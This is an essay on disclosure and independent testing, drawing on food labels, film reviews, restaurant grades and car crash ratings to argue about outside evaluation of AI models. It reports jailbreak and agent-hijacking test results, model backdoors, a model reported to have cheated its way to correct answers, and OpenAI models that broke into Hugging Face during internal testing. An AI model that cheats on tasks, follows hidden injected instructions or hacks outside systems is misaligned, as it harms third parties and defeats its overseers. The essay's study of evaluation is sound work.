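Until the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act made nutrition labels compulsory, American food companies could choose whether to print them on most products. *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices* (Mathios 2000) uses label information and supermarket scanner data to compare salad dressings before and after the change. While labels were voluntary, every low-fat dressing carried one, as the theory of unraveling predicts, but most of the fattier dressings did not, so the unraveling was incomplete.

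According to Dranove and Jin, fat content varied widely among the unlabeled dressings, and those with the most fat lost significant sales once their makers had to disclose it. Without labels, shoppers had mistaken the fattiest dressings for less fatty ones. Cost probably doesn't explain why makers left the labels off, because a label is a cheap and credible way to disclose. Shoppers who bought dressing for its taste may not have cared much about fat, which would have weakened the pressure on makers to disclose.

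Film studios offer a more direct test of how audiences interpret silence. They usually show films to critics before release but sometimes withhold one. Brown and colleagues collected data on all 1,414 films that opened in more than 600 American theaters between 2000 and 2009. Studios had withheld 163 of them. The withheld films were mostly bad, averaging about 30 on a scale that put the average film near 50, and none reached 67.

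Audiences were not skeptical enough to stay away from withheld films, which earned more than reviewed films of similar quality. *To Review or Not to Review?* (Brown, Camerer and Lovallo, 2012) put the difference in American box-office revenue at 10 to 30%, after allowing for other features of the films. The later study also compared withheld films with those that a studio would have been about equally likely to withhold, and found a difference of 35 to 55%. Viewers then rated the withheld films about half a point lower, on a ten-point scale, than comparable films that critics had seen, which suggests that they had expected something better.

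Brown and colleagues warn that their regressions do not prove that withholding a film from critics caused the extra revenue, because studios may choose to withhold films that are likely to do well without reviews. For 2000 to 2005 alone, the difference was not statistically significant. But the effect was weaker in foreign markets such as Mexico, where films tended to open after the American reviews had come out. This fits the idea that audiences at home were misjudging what the lack of reviews meant. Studios withheld about 6% of films in the earlier years and about 18% in the later ones, and Brown and colleagues suggest that studios gradually learned how little audiences minded. AI developers could learn the same lesson if a few of them skip outside testing and lose no customers.

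Laboratory games avoid the problem of studios choosing their films. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) gave one player private information and let them choose whether to share it with a second player, who then had to act. The first players shared good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld depended on how they expected the second player to react, and their expectations were right on average. Many second players who were told nothing were not skeptical enough unless they got repeated feedback.

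Moviegoers find out within two hours whether a film is good, and they still seem to learn slowly. A company that buys access to an AI model may never find out whether the model could have helped someone make a weapon, so it could go on trusting an untested developer for years.

Buyers seem to respond when makers have to disclose. In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted for hygiene grade cards, and the rule took effect in January 1998. Inspectors gave a card to every restaurant they visited, but each city decided whether restaurants had to display it. Many cities took months to require display, and Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), used the delay to compare compulsory with voluntary display.

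Jin and Leslie matched inspection scores to tax records for 13,544 restaurants. Before hygiene grade cards were introduced, a restaurant's revenue did not vary with its hygiene score. Afterwards, restaurants with an A earned about 5% more than those with a B, and the cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. Compulsory display improved hygiene only slightly more than voluntary display did. This seems to be good evidence for unraveling, though Jin and Leslie caution that owners in the voluntary cities may have expected display to become compulsory soon. By the end of 1998, 80% of restaurants were in cities that required it.

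Their best-known finding, a 20% fall in hospital admissions for foodborne illness, is much less reliable than their findings on revenue and inspection scores. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, reported that it did not hold with better data and methods. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit Southern California before grading began, and nearby counties that never changed their grading showed the same fall. In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion but acknowledged that the decline was insignificant when they compared Los Angeles with the rest of Southern California.

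Los Angeles also had an advantage over AI evaluators, whom developers can turn away. Its inspectors entered every kitchen whether or not the owner agreed, and only displaying the result was ever voluntary.

Good makers sometimes stay silent too. Maricopa County in Arizona introduced voluntary grades for restaurants in 2011. Bederson, Jin and colleagues (2016) found in *Incomplete Disclosure* that only 58% of later inspections led to a grade online. Restaurants with worse inspections were generally less likely to post, but among those with an A, the better ones posted less often than the weaker ones. Bederson and colleagues think some of the best were countersignaling, or showing confidence by not bothering to prove themselves. An AI developer with a strong reputation for safety might refuse evaluation for the same reason.

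American health insurers show a similar overlap in quality between those that disclose and those that refuse. Only about half of the country's health maintenance organizations volunteered their quality data to a national rating body, and some of those told it not to publish the results under their names. Dranove and Jin report that the plans that allowed publication were better on average, but many that didn't were just as good. Refusal is therefore evidence of a worse product, but too weak to show that any particular maker's product is worse.

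### When a dangerous result is good advertising

Unraveling also requires everyone to agree on which results are good. Car buyers and safety officials both prefer the car that protects its driver better. But a high score on a dangerous-capability evaluation alarms governments and may attract customers. The skills that let GPT-6.2 Astra break into Zero Energy are close to those a security company would pay for. Biology results are somewhat ambiguous too, since drug companies want a model that knows a lot about pathogens.

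A developer can stay silent because it has a dangerous model and fears regulation, or because it has a weak model and fears losing sales.

A variation on the earlier model shows how much this matters. Suppose that danger scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, disclosure is free and all outsiders are skeptical of developers who stay silent. Half the developers care mainly about customers and want to look as capable as possible, while the other half care mainly about regulators and want to look as harmless as possible. Outsiders don't know which group a developer belongs to.

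Let *e* be the score that outsiders expect of a silent developer. Developers who want to impress customers disclose any score above *e*, and those who want to reassure regulators disclose any score below *e*. The silent group is therefore made up of the first kind with scores from 0 to *e* and the second kind with scores from *e* to 1. This group is half of all developers, and its scores cover the whole range evenly. Its average score is 0.5, the same as the whole industry's, and that is what outsiders will expect. They can't learn anything from silence about how dangerous a model is, even though disclosure is free and nobody is naive.

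In practice, outsiders usually know something about a developer's motives, which helps them interpret its silence. If a company sells security tools but says nothing about its model's hacking ability, the model is probably weak at hacking. Silence is more worrying from a company that faces new regulation and has already shown that its model is very capable at ordinary programming.

Tests of a developer's protections are easier to interpret. Some customers dislike models that refuse requests, but few would prefer a company whose model weights are easy to steal or one that fails to notice when its own AI agents misbehave. A good result pleases both customers and regulators, so the developer has less to lose by publishing it. A developer that publishes high hacking scores but allows no outside test of its safeguards therefore gives more cause for suspicion than one that does the reverse.

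## Testing a product without its maker's consent

A maker's refusal stops a test only if the tester needs the maker's help. Early crash testers and consumer magazines did not need it, because they could buy the product.

Euro NCAP published its first crash test results in February 1997. Until then, car makers in Europe only had to pass basic legal crash tests, and nobody published how well each car did. According to Global NCAP's *Euro NCAP Marks 20th Anniversary Of Life-Saving Crash Tests* (2017), leading manufacturers attacked the new tests as so severe that no car could earn four stars, then the maximum. But they could keep a car out of the tests only by keeping it off the market.

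### How testers get hold of products

*Consumer Reports*, an American magazine founded in 1936, takes no advertising and is funded mainly by subscriptions and donations. Its staff buy products as ordinary customers, at full price and without saying whom they work for. Because the purchase is anonymous, the maker can't refuse it or supply an unusually good example. AI testers have already been given such an example. In April 2025 Meta gave LMArena, a site that ranks chatbots, a version of Llama 4 that was tuned for conversation and differed from the one it released for download.

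IIHS buys cars from dealers too. According to IIHS's *Who we are*, the three insurance associations that founded it represented 80% of the American car insurance market. Insurers pay for injuries and repairs, so they gain from safer cars, and no car maker controls their income. An affiliate, the Highway Loss Data Institute, can compare models without crash tests by using claims data from companies that insure more than 85% of the country's private passenger vehicles.

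The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that runs US NCAP, cannot afford to test every model. It picks those it expects to sell in large numbers, especially new and redesigned ones, and gets the cars through dealers. This covers most new cars on the road with relatively few tests. Sales would be a poorer guide for AI testers, because an AI model with few users can still be the best at hacking.

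Crash testing is expensive even when the tester doesn't need anyone's permission. In its first twenty years, Euro NCAP spent more than €160 million on testing and crashed about 1,800 cars to publish some 630 ratings. That is nearly three cars and about €250,000 per rating, not counting the price of the cars.

### Tests that makers pay for

Makers contributed money and data only later, once good results had become valuable to them. In 1987 NHTSA began to let manufacturers pay for tests of models it had not chosen, provided the tests followed NHTSA's procedures. Euro NCAP lets a maker sponsor the assessment of a new car, which helps the maker have a rating ready for the launch. Euro NCAP still selects the individual cars, from dealers or, if the model is not yet on sale, from the maker's production. IIHS also takes requests from makers, who reimburse it for the car.

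A carmaker's payment to sponsor a test creates a conflict of interest, but the tester keeps control of the procedure and the result, and it can test the car even if the maker declines to sponsor it. By contrast, UK AISI could not have tested GPT-6.2 Astra if OpenAI had refused to supply it.

Crash testers also accept some data from makers, and Euro NCAP's pedestrian test shows how they can check it. The test measures how badly the front of a car would injure a pedestrian's head. Euro NCAP divides the bonnet and windscreen into a grid, and the maker predicts a score for each point. Euro NCAP then fires a dummy head at a random sample of points and compares the measured score with the predicted one. If the measured score for the sample is 90% of the predicted score, Euro NCAP multiplies the maker's predicted score for the whole grid by 0.9. A maker therefore gains nothing on average by exaggerating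 all its predictions.

An AI evaluator could check a developer's own tests in a similar way, by re-running a random selection of them. The evaluator would need the same version of the model that the developer used, and someone other than the developer would have to choose the tests on the list.

### Makers in court

Makers that could not prevent a test sometimes sued over the result. In 1970 *Consumer Reports* reviewed the Bose 901 loudspeaker and wrote that the sound of individual instruments tended to wander "about the room". The engineer who tested it had heard the sound move along the wall between the two speakers. Bose sued Consumers Union, the magazine's publisher, for disparaging its product. A federal trial judge found that the statement was false and that the engineer must have known it, and awarded Bose about $115,000.

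An appeals court reversed the judgment, and the Supreme Court upheld the reversal in *Bose v. Consumers Union* (1984). Both courts assumed that Bose had to prove "actual malice", meaning that the magazine knew its statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. The Supreme Court ruled that appeals judges must examine the evidence of malice for themselves, and found that a badly chosen phrase was not enough to prove it. The Court did not decide whether the demanding actual malice standard applies to every product review.

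Suzuki's case was more dangerous for testers because Suzuki challenged the test itself. In 1988 *Consumer Reports* rated the Suzuki Samurai, a small off-road vehicle, "Not Acceptable" after it tipped up during a sharp avoidance maneuver. Suzuki sued in 1996, arguing that the testers wanted the Samurai to fail and had changed the course after it repeatedly completed the original one without tipping. A trial judge dismissed the case, but a federal appeals court revived it in 2002, ruling that a jury could reasonably find that the magazine had rigged the test. In a 2004 settlement, Consumers Union, the magazine's publisher, didn't pay or retract anything, but clarified that it had not meant to say the Samurai rolled over easily in ordinary driving.

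American law gives testers wide protection for honest mistakes, but much less if they adjust a test until the product fails. An AI evaluator can reduce its legal risk by choosing its tests before it sees any results. Even a tester that wins may spend years in court, which a small nonprofit might not survive. California, where several of the largest AI developers are based, offers some help. State law lets judges dismiss weak suits over public speech early and make the plaintiff pay the defendant's legal costs. In 2004, a federal judge there used the law to dismiss a suit by the retailer Sharper Image over a review of its air purifier, and Sharper Image paid about $525,000 of the publisher's legal costs.

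All these cases were about what a tester could publish. Suzuki could not stop Consumers Union from buying a Samurai, but an AI developer can often stop a tester from using its model, depending on how it releases the model.

### Models anyone can download

Open-weight models are the easiest AI models to test without the developer's consent, because the developer publishes the weights. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, ran the model on its own cloud servers without using Z.ai's service, and dated its report 8 July. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers cyberattacks, safeguards, and resistance to "hijacking", in which hidden instructions in an email or document take over an AI agent. Z.ai had published no results of its own in any of these areas.

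To test models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, CAISI used a public test called ExploitBench. A model gets a flawed version of V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, along with the patch that fixes the flaw, and must build the most powerful attack it can. The test covers 41 flaws, and the score is the share of possible steps the model achieves, from crashing the program to running arbitrary code. CAISI also set difficult capture-the-flag problems and used a private test called PortBench, which requires the model to rewrite a program in another language. The table gives some of the percentage scores.

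| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| Capture the flag | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| High-school mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

These models now score about the same on the mathematics test but differ widely on the cyber tests. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about as capable at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier.

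CAISI also didn't need the developer's help to test GLM-5.2 without filters, because it ran the weights itself. Downloaded weights include a model's trained refusals but not the developer's separate filters. For a fair comparison, CAISI tested the American models with their filters off, which normally requires the developer's help. It left every model's trained refusals in place, but anyone who has the weights can remove those too, so the scores may understate what a determined attacker could get from GLM-5.2.

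GLM-5.2's refusals depended on how a request was worded. It refused most of 30 plainly malicious requests but none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which required it to build attacks but included no stated bad purpose.

A tester working without the maker's help can get a poor result just by setting the product up badly. When CAISI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2, it guarded against this by using Z.ai's recommended settings and reproducing two of its published scores. GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower on mathematics tests without a prompt that Z.ai recommends for them.

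CAISI's work on another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, shows how a developer can make its model look better by choosing its own tests. By DeepSeek's figures, the model was about level with American models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026) ran nine benchmarks, some of them private, and found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI was able to reproduce DeepSeek's score on a well-known science test, so the two had not simply measured the same thing differently. The gap appeared mostly on tests that DeepSeek had not reported, such as PortBench, where V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. A random check of the maker's figures, like Euro NCAP's, would have missed this, because the figures could all be accurate and still give a flattering picture. CAISI had also committed to its benchmarks in advance, which makes it harder to accuse CAISI of doing what Suzuki alleged.

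The evaluation of Kimi K3 shows how much access to the weights matters. Moonshot launched the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI could run only some of their cyber tests for their joint report of 23 July because of how the model was hosted (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench but never ran code of its choice on the target, which the strongest models did for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. In The Last Ones, the simulated company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. The estimate of its overall cyber ability was less certain than for other models because it was based on ExploitBench alone. UK AISI planned to run its fuller set of tests once it could download the weights, according to Import AI (2026).

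Even when testers have a model's weights, its scores depend on their setup. GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench in the joint report, but CAISI alone had measured 21.4% two weeks earlier. That difference hardly matters when comparing GLM-5.2 with the leading models, which score 40% or more, but a difference of that size could put a model on the other side of a legal threshold.

CAISI has a stake in the outcome. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models, and its first such evaluation, in September 2025, came with a statement from the Commerce Secretary that "American AI dominates". NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when the testers used a common trick for getting past refusals,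 compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow an attacker's hidden instructions. Readers may fairly suspect bias when a government says it wants its own companies to win. But anyone can download the same DeepSeek models and repeat the public tests, which protects against a biased tester better than a promise of neutrality does.

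CAISI's results have also been mixed. It found Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking heavily censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, and only modestly better than an earlier DeepSeek model. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 40% on a set of hacking challenges where GPT-5 scored 73.5%, but slightly beat GPT-5 on one of the mathematics tests. CAISI also judged GLM-5.2 probably harder to hijack than other open-weight models.

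By the autumn of 2026 several organizations were testing the Chinese model GLM-5.3. Z.ai launched it on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). CAISI published an assessment on 17 September. On 29 September Anthropic published *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026), which found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64 to 100% of the time. Anthropic sells a rival product and reported that its own safeguarded models resisted the same attacks, so its findings alone would not be conclusive. But Irregular also tested the model, and *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported both successful multistage attacks and violations of instructions. On 30 October Japan's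 AI Safety Institute published its own evaluation, which found the model more than twice as good at writing attack code as its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞 (*中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」*, 2026).

Once the weights were public, all of these testers could have evaluated Z.ai's model even if the company had refused permission.

This kind of testing has limits. Results may come too late to prevent misuse, because attackers can copy a model's weights on the first day, whereas a report published three weeks after a car goes on sale can still protect most of its eventual buyers. A tester who has the weights but no record of how the developer trained the model may also miss some behavior. For example, a model could have a backdoor, meaning hidden behavior that appears only in response to a particular input, and a tester who never tries that input will not see it. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026)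 warned that Chinese models may differ from others in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. Looking for backdoors in foreign models is now part of CAISI's official work, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

Open-weight models are also not usually the most dangerous ones, since new capabilities tend to appear first in models that outsiders cannot download. UK AISI estimated in July 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed closed models by 4 to 7 months in cyber ability, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a similar figure for GLM-5.3.

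### Models anyone can pay to use

Most of the strongest American models are closed, meaning customers send requests to the developer's servers and never receive the weights. A tester can usually buy access, and the low cost of UK AISI's runs suggests the price need not be an obstacle.

Unlike someone who buys a car, a customer who pays for a closed model doesn't own it and has only a contract that the developer can end. The contract may also forbid the test. OpenAI's terms of use, for example, have barred customers from getting around its usage limits or safety measures, but a tester has to try to get around the safety measures to learn how well they work. Developers also limit how many requests an account can make in a given time, which can rule out the hundreds of long runs needed to measure a rare failure.

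The developer can also close the tester's account. In late 2023 the artist Reid Southen found that Midjourney, an image generator, would produce near copies of film stills, and Midjourney banned him while he was still investigating. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, saying that OpenAI had broken its terms. It said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. At least one developer therefore accepts that rivals should be able to test its models, though Anthropic grants this access voluntarily and could withdraw it.

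Unlike a car in IIHS's laboratory, an AI product can change between tests, so a tester may also be unable to tell what it has tested. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) found that GPT-4's accuracy in judging whether numbers were prime fell from 84% in the March 2023 version to 51% in the June version. They could compare the two because OpenAI had labeled them by date. Developers can change the filters around a model without labeling the change, and a tester who gets a different answer the next month may not know whether the model, the filters or chance was responsible.

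Software companies used contracts to restrict testers long before modern AI. Oracle's database license has forbidden customers to publish benchmark results without its permission. Such a term is called a DeWitt clause, after the computer scientist whose tests provoked it. In the United States, the Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 voids terms in standard-form contracts that stop individuals from publishing reviews or performance assessments. The act mainly protects the person who writes the review. It does not oblige a company to keep serving a tester or to let anyone attack its safeguards.

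OpenAI and Anthropic now require organizations to register before using their most capable cyber models, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. This is a reasonable precaution against criminals, but it means an independent tester again needs the developer's approval.

### A safe harbor for good-faith testers

A safe harbor for good-faith testers could remove some of these obstacles. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argued that developers should make two commitments. The legal commitment is not to sue researchers who follow the company's rules for reporting flaws. The technical commitment is not to suspend these researchers' accounts for testing, or at least to offer a fair way to appeal. More than 350 researchers, journalists and others signed an open letter in support.

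The idea of testing a product without its maker's consent comes from computer security, where hackers who report flaws once risked prosecution. In 2022 the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. The policy does not stop companies from bringing civil suits. It was also written for security flaws, so it is unclear how far it would cover someone who tests whether a chatbot will explain how to grow a pathogen.

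Researchers also asked for an exemption from the federal ban on breaking digital locks to test AI models for bias and other harms. The US Copyright Office turned them down in October 2024. It concluded that their difficulties came mainly from the companies' control of their own platforms, such as the power to close accounts, and not from the ban. That supports the case for the technical commitment, because researchers who are protected from lawsuits still need accounts to run their tests.

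The main objection to a safe harbor is that it would also protect people who misuse the product. Someone who wants help with a weapon could claim to be testing the safeguards, and the developer might hesitate to cut them off. This is a weak objection to the legal commitment, since the prospect of a civil suit is unlikely to deter a criminal, and a company's promise not to sue does not prevent prosecution. It is a stronger objection to the technical commitment, because a real tester and a real attacker may send the same requests, and every day the developer leaves the account open could help the attacker.

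Registering researchers in advance deals with much of this problem. Longpre and colleagues suggested that a university or another trusted body could vet them, so that the developer does not pick its own critics. A developer could also let a vetted tester continue while withholding the most dangerous parts of an answer. However, vetting takes time and favors established institutions, even though unknown outsiders sometimes find the flaw.

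Developers have adopted parts of the safe harbor that Longpre and colleagues proposed. By 2024 OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta all offered some legal protection for security research, and OpenAI extended its protection to some research on model safety after seeing a draft of the proposal. Longpre and colleagues objected that Meta and Anthropic reserved the right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, which makes the protection less reliable for researchers whose findings would embarrass the company. Developers have been much slower to protect researchers from losing their accounts, and Brundage and colleagues were still calling for safe harbors in January 2026.

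Even a generous safe harbor would not give testers a model with its safeguards off, so they would still need the developer's help to measure its underlying capability.

### Models that are not for sale

Evaluators cannot test a model by buying access if its developer does not sell it. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but withheld it from general release because of its hacking ability. It gave access to selected defenders, who according to Fasano and colleagues found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) reported that, among American agencies, the National Security Agency and CAISI had access but the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend civilian government networks, did not.

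Outsiders couldn't freely study a model with comparable abilities until more than four months later, when Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 and attackers could use it too. Anthropic's caution may have been right, since a general release would have given attackers these abilities sooner. But the more careful a developer is about releasing a dangerous model, the more independent testers depend on the developer's cooperation.

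Models that a company uses only internally are even harder for outsiders to test. These models can still do harm outside the company, as the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face did while they were in internal testing. Car makers also have secret prototypes, but a prototype on a private track endangers few people outside the company. Testers cannot buy access to an AI model at that stage, so any pressure has to target the developer's decision to grant it.

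## Ratings

One way to press reluctant developers to submit to evaluation is to rate them publicly. A rating is a published grade that an outside body gives competing products or companies on a single scale, so that buyers can compare them. Most buyers cannot interpret a raw test result. When Euro NCAP (1997) crashed a Volvo S40, the brake pedal moved back 164 mm and the steering wheel 59 mm. Few buyers would know whether that was good, but they could understand that the S40 had earned four stars and the other 12 family cars in its group had not. UK AISI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 runs is also a raw result.

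A rating also differs from a pass/fail certificate because it distinguishes between products that pass. Every new car on sale in Europe has legal approval, so buyers can't use approval to choose between cars, and a maker gets no credit for doing better than the law requires. According to SWOV, the Dutch institute for road safety research, a car that only meets the approval requirements gets no stars in Euro NCAP's safety ratings.

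### How Euro NCAP's opponents came to advertise its stars

Euro NCAP's first results covered seven small cars. The Ford Fiesta and Volkswagen Polo got three stars out of four, and the Fiat Punto, Nissan Micra, Vauxhall Corsa and Renault Clio got two. The Rover 100, a top seller, got one. What Car?'s *The history of Euro NCAP crash tests* describes how the front of the car's cabin caved in and the dummy's head missed the airbag and hit the front pillar. The result put off so many buyers that Rover soon withdrew the car from sale. The Rover 100 was an update of the 1980 Austin Metro, so Rover might have dropped it soon anyway.

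Manufacturers claimed that no car could earn four stars, but five months later the Volvo S40 did. After that, other makers could no longer call the standard impossible. Volvo can't have redesigned the car in five months, so the S40 isn't evidence that ratings had already changed how companies built cars.

Euro NCAP continued to publish new results about twice a year. In *The European New Car Assessment Programme* (2016), Van Ratingen, Williams and colleagues recount how makers set aside their reservations and began to sponsor tests of their own cars. In June 2001 the Renault Laguna became the first car to earn five stars for protecting its occupants, helped by an optional new test in which the car slides sideways into a pole. The test gave makers credit for airbags that protect the head in such crashes, which some had already begun to fit. Renault then used its stars in advertising, according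 to the European Commission. In 2004 it earned five stars with a very small car, the Modus, after people had suggested that this was out of reach. By 2017 nine out of ten cars sold in Europe had a Euro NCAP rating.

Ratings share the credit for safer cars with European law, which changed at almost the same time. From October 1998 new models had to pass realistic front and side crash tests, which the industry had strongly opposed. Ward (2018), in *Crashing Cars To Save Lives*, credits those legal tests with halving deaths among vehicle occupants. Euro NCAP's anniversary statement, which Global NCAP also published, says its ratings helped save more than 78,000 lives. That figure estimates all car occupant deaths prevented between 1998 and 2015, when the law was also having its effect, so the two claims can't be added together. The law does not explain the Laguna's fifth star, however, because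 European regulators had no pole test.

### The small overlap test

An American test that no law required gives cleaner evidence. By 2012 nearly every car earned a good rating in IIHS's older frontal test, in which 40% of the car's width hits a barrier. But people were still dying in crashes that involved only a front corner, such as when a car clips a tree, so IIHS introduced a small overlap test. In this test, 25% of the car's width hits a rigid barrier at 40 mph, and the impact largely misses the main structure that carmakers had designed to absorb a frontal crash.

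In August 2012 IIHS published results for 11 midsize luxury and near-luxury cars. Insurance Journal (2012) reported that only three did well. The Acura TL and Volvo S60 earned a "good" rating and the Infiniti G an "acceptable" one. Four cars, including the BMW 3 Series, were rated "marginal". The Mercedes C-Class, the Audi A4 and two Lexus models were rated "poor".

Carmakers reacted within months. *Honda Shines, Toyota Falls in Latest IIHS Crash Tests* (2012) lists changes to two Subarus in August, two Volkswagens in October, the Nissan Altima in November and the Ford Fusion in December. IIHS had told makers how the test worked, so those able to alter a car quickly could do so before it was rated. By June 2016, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of these earned a good rating, according to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016). Some makers strengthened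 only the side of the car that IIHS tested.

Porsche's engineers told Jalopnik that they had added 110 pounds to the Cayenne for this one test (*The Toughest Car Crash Test Just Got Even Tougher*). *Structural design strategies for improved small overlap crashworthiness performance* (Mueller, Brethwaite and colleagues, 2014) compared eight models before and after redesign and found that the barrier pushed 6 to 45 cm less far into the cabin after the redesign. In three cases the new structure raised the risk of injury because the maker had not adjusted the belts and airbags to suit it. Still, the share of vehicles earning a good rating rose from about 10% when the program began to virtually all by 2023.

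IIHS also tried to find out whether the rating increased sales. *Survey of Volvo Dealers about Effects of Small Overlap Frontal Crash Test* (Cicchino, 2012) reports interviews with 206 of Volvo's 314 American dealers in the weeks after the results. About half said more customers were asking about the S60. Among the 158 dealers that gave sales figures, S60 sales rose 41%, from 267 in the week before the announcement to 376 in the week after. Sales of all Volvos rose 18%.

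The 41% figure is impressive but depends on a slow starting week. For 156 dealers, Cicchino gives sales for four weeks, which makes it possible to separate the S60 from other Volvos:

| Week (2012) | S60 | Other Volvos |
|---|---|---|
| 29 July – 4 August | 317 | 729 |
| 5 – 11 August | 261 | 537 |
| 12 – 18 August (results published on the 14th) | 329 | 493 |
| 19 – 25 August | 369 | 575 |

S60 sales rose by 16% measured from the first of these weeks. They rose by 21% from the first two weeks to the last two, while sales of other Volvos fell by 16% and Volvo's total sales fell by 4%. The rating seems to have helped the S60, since it did much better than the other cars in the same showrooms, but some of its new buyers might otherwise have bought another Volvo. IIHS did not survey dealers for any other make, so there is no control group, and nobody recorded whether the cars with poor ratings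 lost sales.

Subaru and Volkswagen changed their cars without waiting for better evidence. They may have had private sales research or assumed that a poor grade would hurt them. A rating can therefore change what makers do even if its real effect on sales is modest, as long as they believe it affects sales.

### Whether higher-rated cars protect people better

If ratings did not predict what happens in real crashes, makers would be competing over a number that meant nothing. For cars, researchers can check this against accident records. IIHS (2025) reports how much less likely a driver is to die in a car rated good than in one rated poor:

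| IIHS test | Type of real crash | Lower risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| Original moderate overlap | Head-on, with a similar vehicle | 46% |
| Original side | Left side | 70% |
| Driver-side small overlap | Any frontal crash | 12% |

The figure for the small overlap test is low partly because federal records don't identify small overlap crashes. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) explains that researchers had to count every kind of frontal crash, including many the test was never meant to represent. The intermediate grades fall in the right order, with risk 11% lower for cars rated acceptable and 5% lower for those rated marginal. People who choose safe cars may also be more careful drivers, but IIHS compared only drivers who had already crashed, and adjusted for their demographics and for vehicle type and weight.

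The exact size of these effects is uncertain. Cicchino cites a 2005 study that estimated the benefit in head-on crashes at 74%, well above IIHS's current figure of 46%. But European research also finds a benefit. The European Commission says cars with three or four Euro NCAP stars are about 30% safer in collisions with other cars than those with two stars or no rating. *Relationship between Vehicle Safety Ratings and Drivers’ Injury Severity...* describes a study of Euro NCAP ratings that found a clear difference for severe and fatal injuries but none for minor ones.

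### Protecting people who are not the customer

The argument for rating AI developers draws on the history of car ratings. Car buyers care about the grade, so a good grade increases sales, and carmakers compete to earn one. To get reluctant developers with closed models tested, an AI rating would also have to require outside testing for a good grade.

Car buyers have an obvious reason to care how well a car protects its occupants. A company that buys an AI model to write software has much less reason to care whether the model could help a stranger make a pathogen, because the victims would probably be other people. Euro NCAP has rated a similar risk to outsiders since 1997. Its pedestrian test assesses how well a car protects the people it hits, who are almost never its buyers.

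In the first round, no car scored more than two points for pedestrian protection. Even the S40, which stood out in the next round, met regulators' proposed limits at only three test points, all for a child's head. It met none of the limits for an adult's head or for legs.

Carmakers improved occupant protection quickly but did little for pedestrians. In 2002 the European Commission accepted a voluntary agreement with the industry that left out the best available pedestrian tests. Van Ratingen and colleagues write that Euro NCAP then had to deal with an industry unwilling to invest in safer front ends. Euro NCAP revised its own test that year, which brought moderate progress. In a later batch of 12 cars, only the Volkswagen Golf and Honda Jazz earned more than two pedestrian stars, according to AM Online. Peugeot's new 407 got two, although the company had promoted it as one of the safest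 cars for pedestrians.

In 2005 the Citroën C6 became the first car with four pedestrian stars. Its sensors detected when the car hit a pedestrian and raised the bonnet to cushion the impact. Few makers copied it. What Car?'s *Euro NCAP changes crash ratings* (2008) reported that 67% of the cars Euro NCAP tested in 2007 still had only two pedestrian stars, and that Euro NCAP was concerned that makers were pursuing high scores for adult occupants to attract buyers.

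Pedestrian ratings had been public throughout, so buyers could see a car's five stars for occupants beside its two for pedestrians. Carmakers evidently concluded that a low pedestrian rating would not lose them many sales.

Euro NCAP's solution was to stop awarding separate stars. From 2009 each car got one overall rating, and a poor score in any area could hold it down. Van Ratingen (2008), in *The Changing Outlook of Euro NCAP*, set out the minimum pedestrian score for five stars, which would rise in steps so that makers had time to adapt. He also estimated how 60 cars that had five stars for adult protection would do under the new rules:

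| Rules for | Minimum pedestrian score for five stars | Cars that would keep five stars, of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 25% | 18 |
| 2010 | 40% | 4 |
| 2012 | 60% | 0 |

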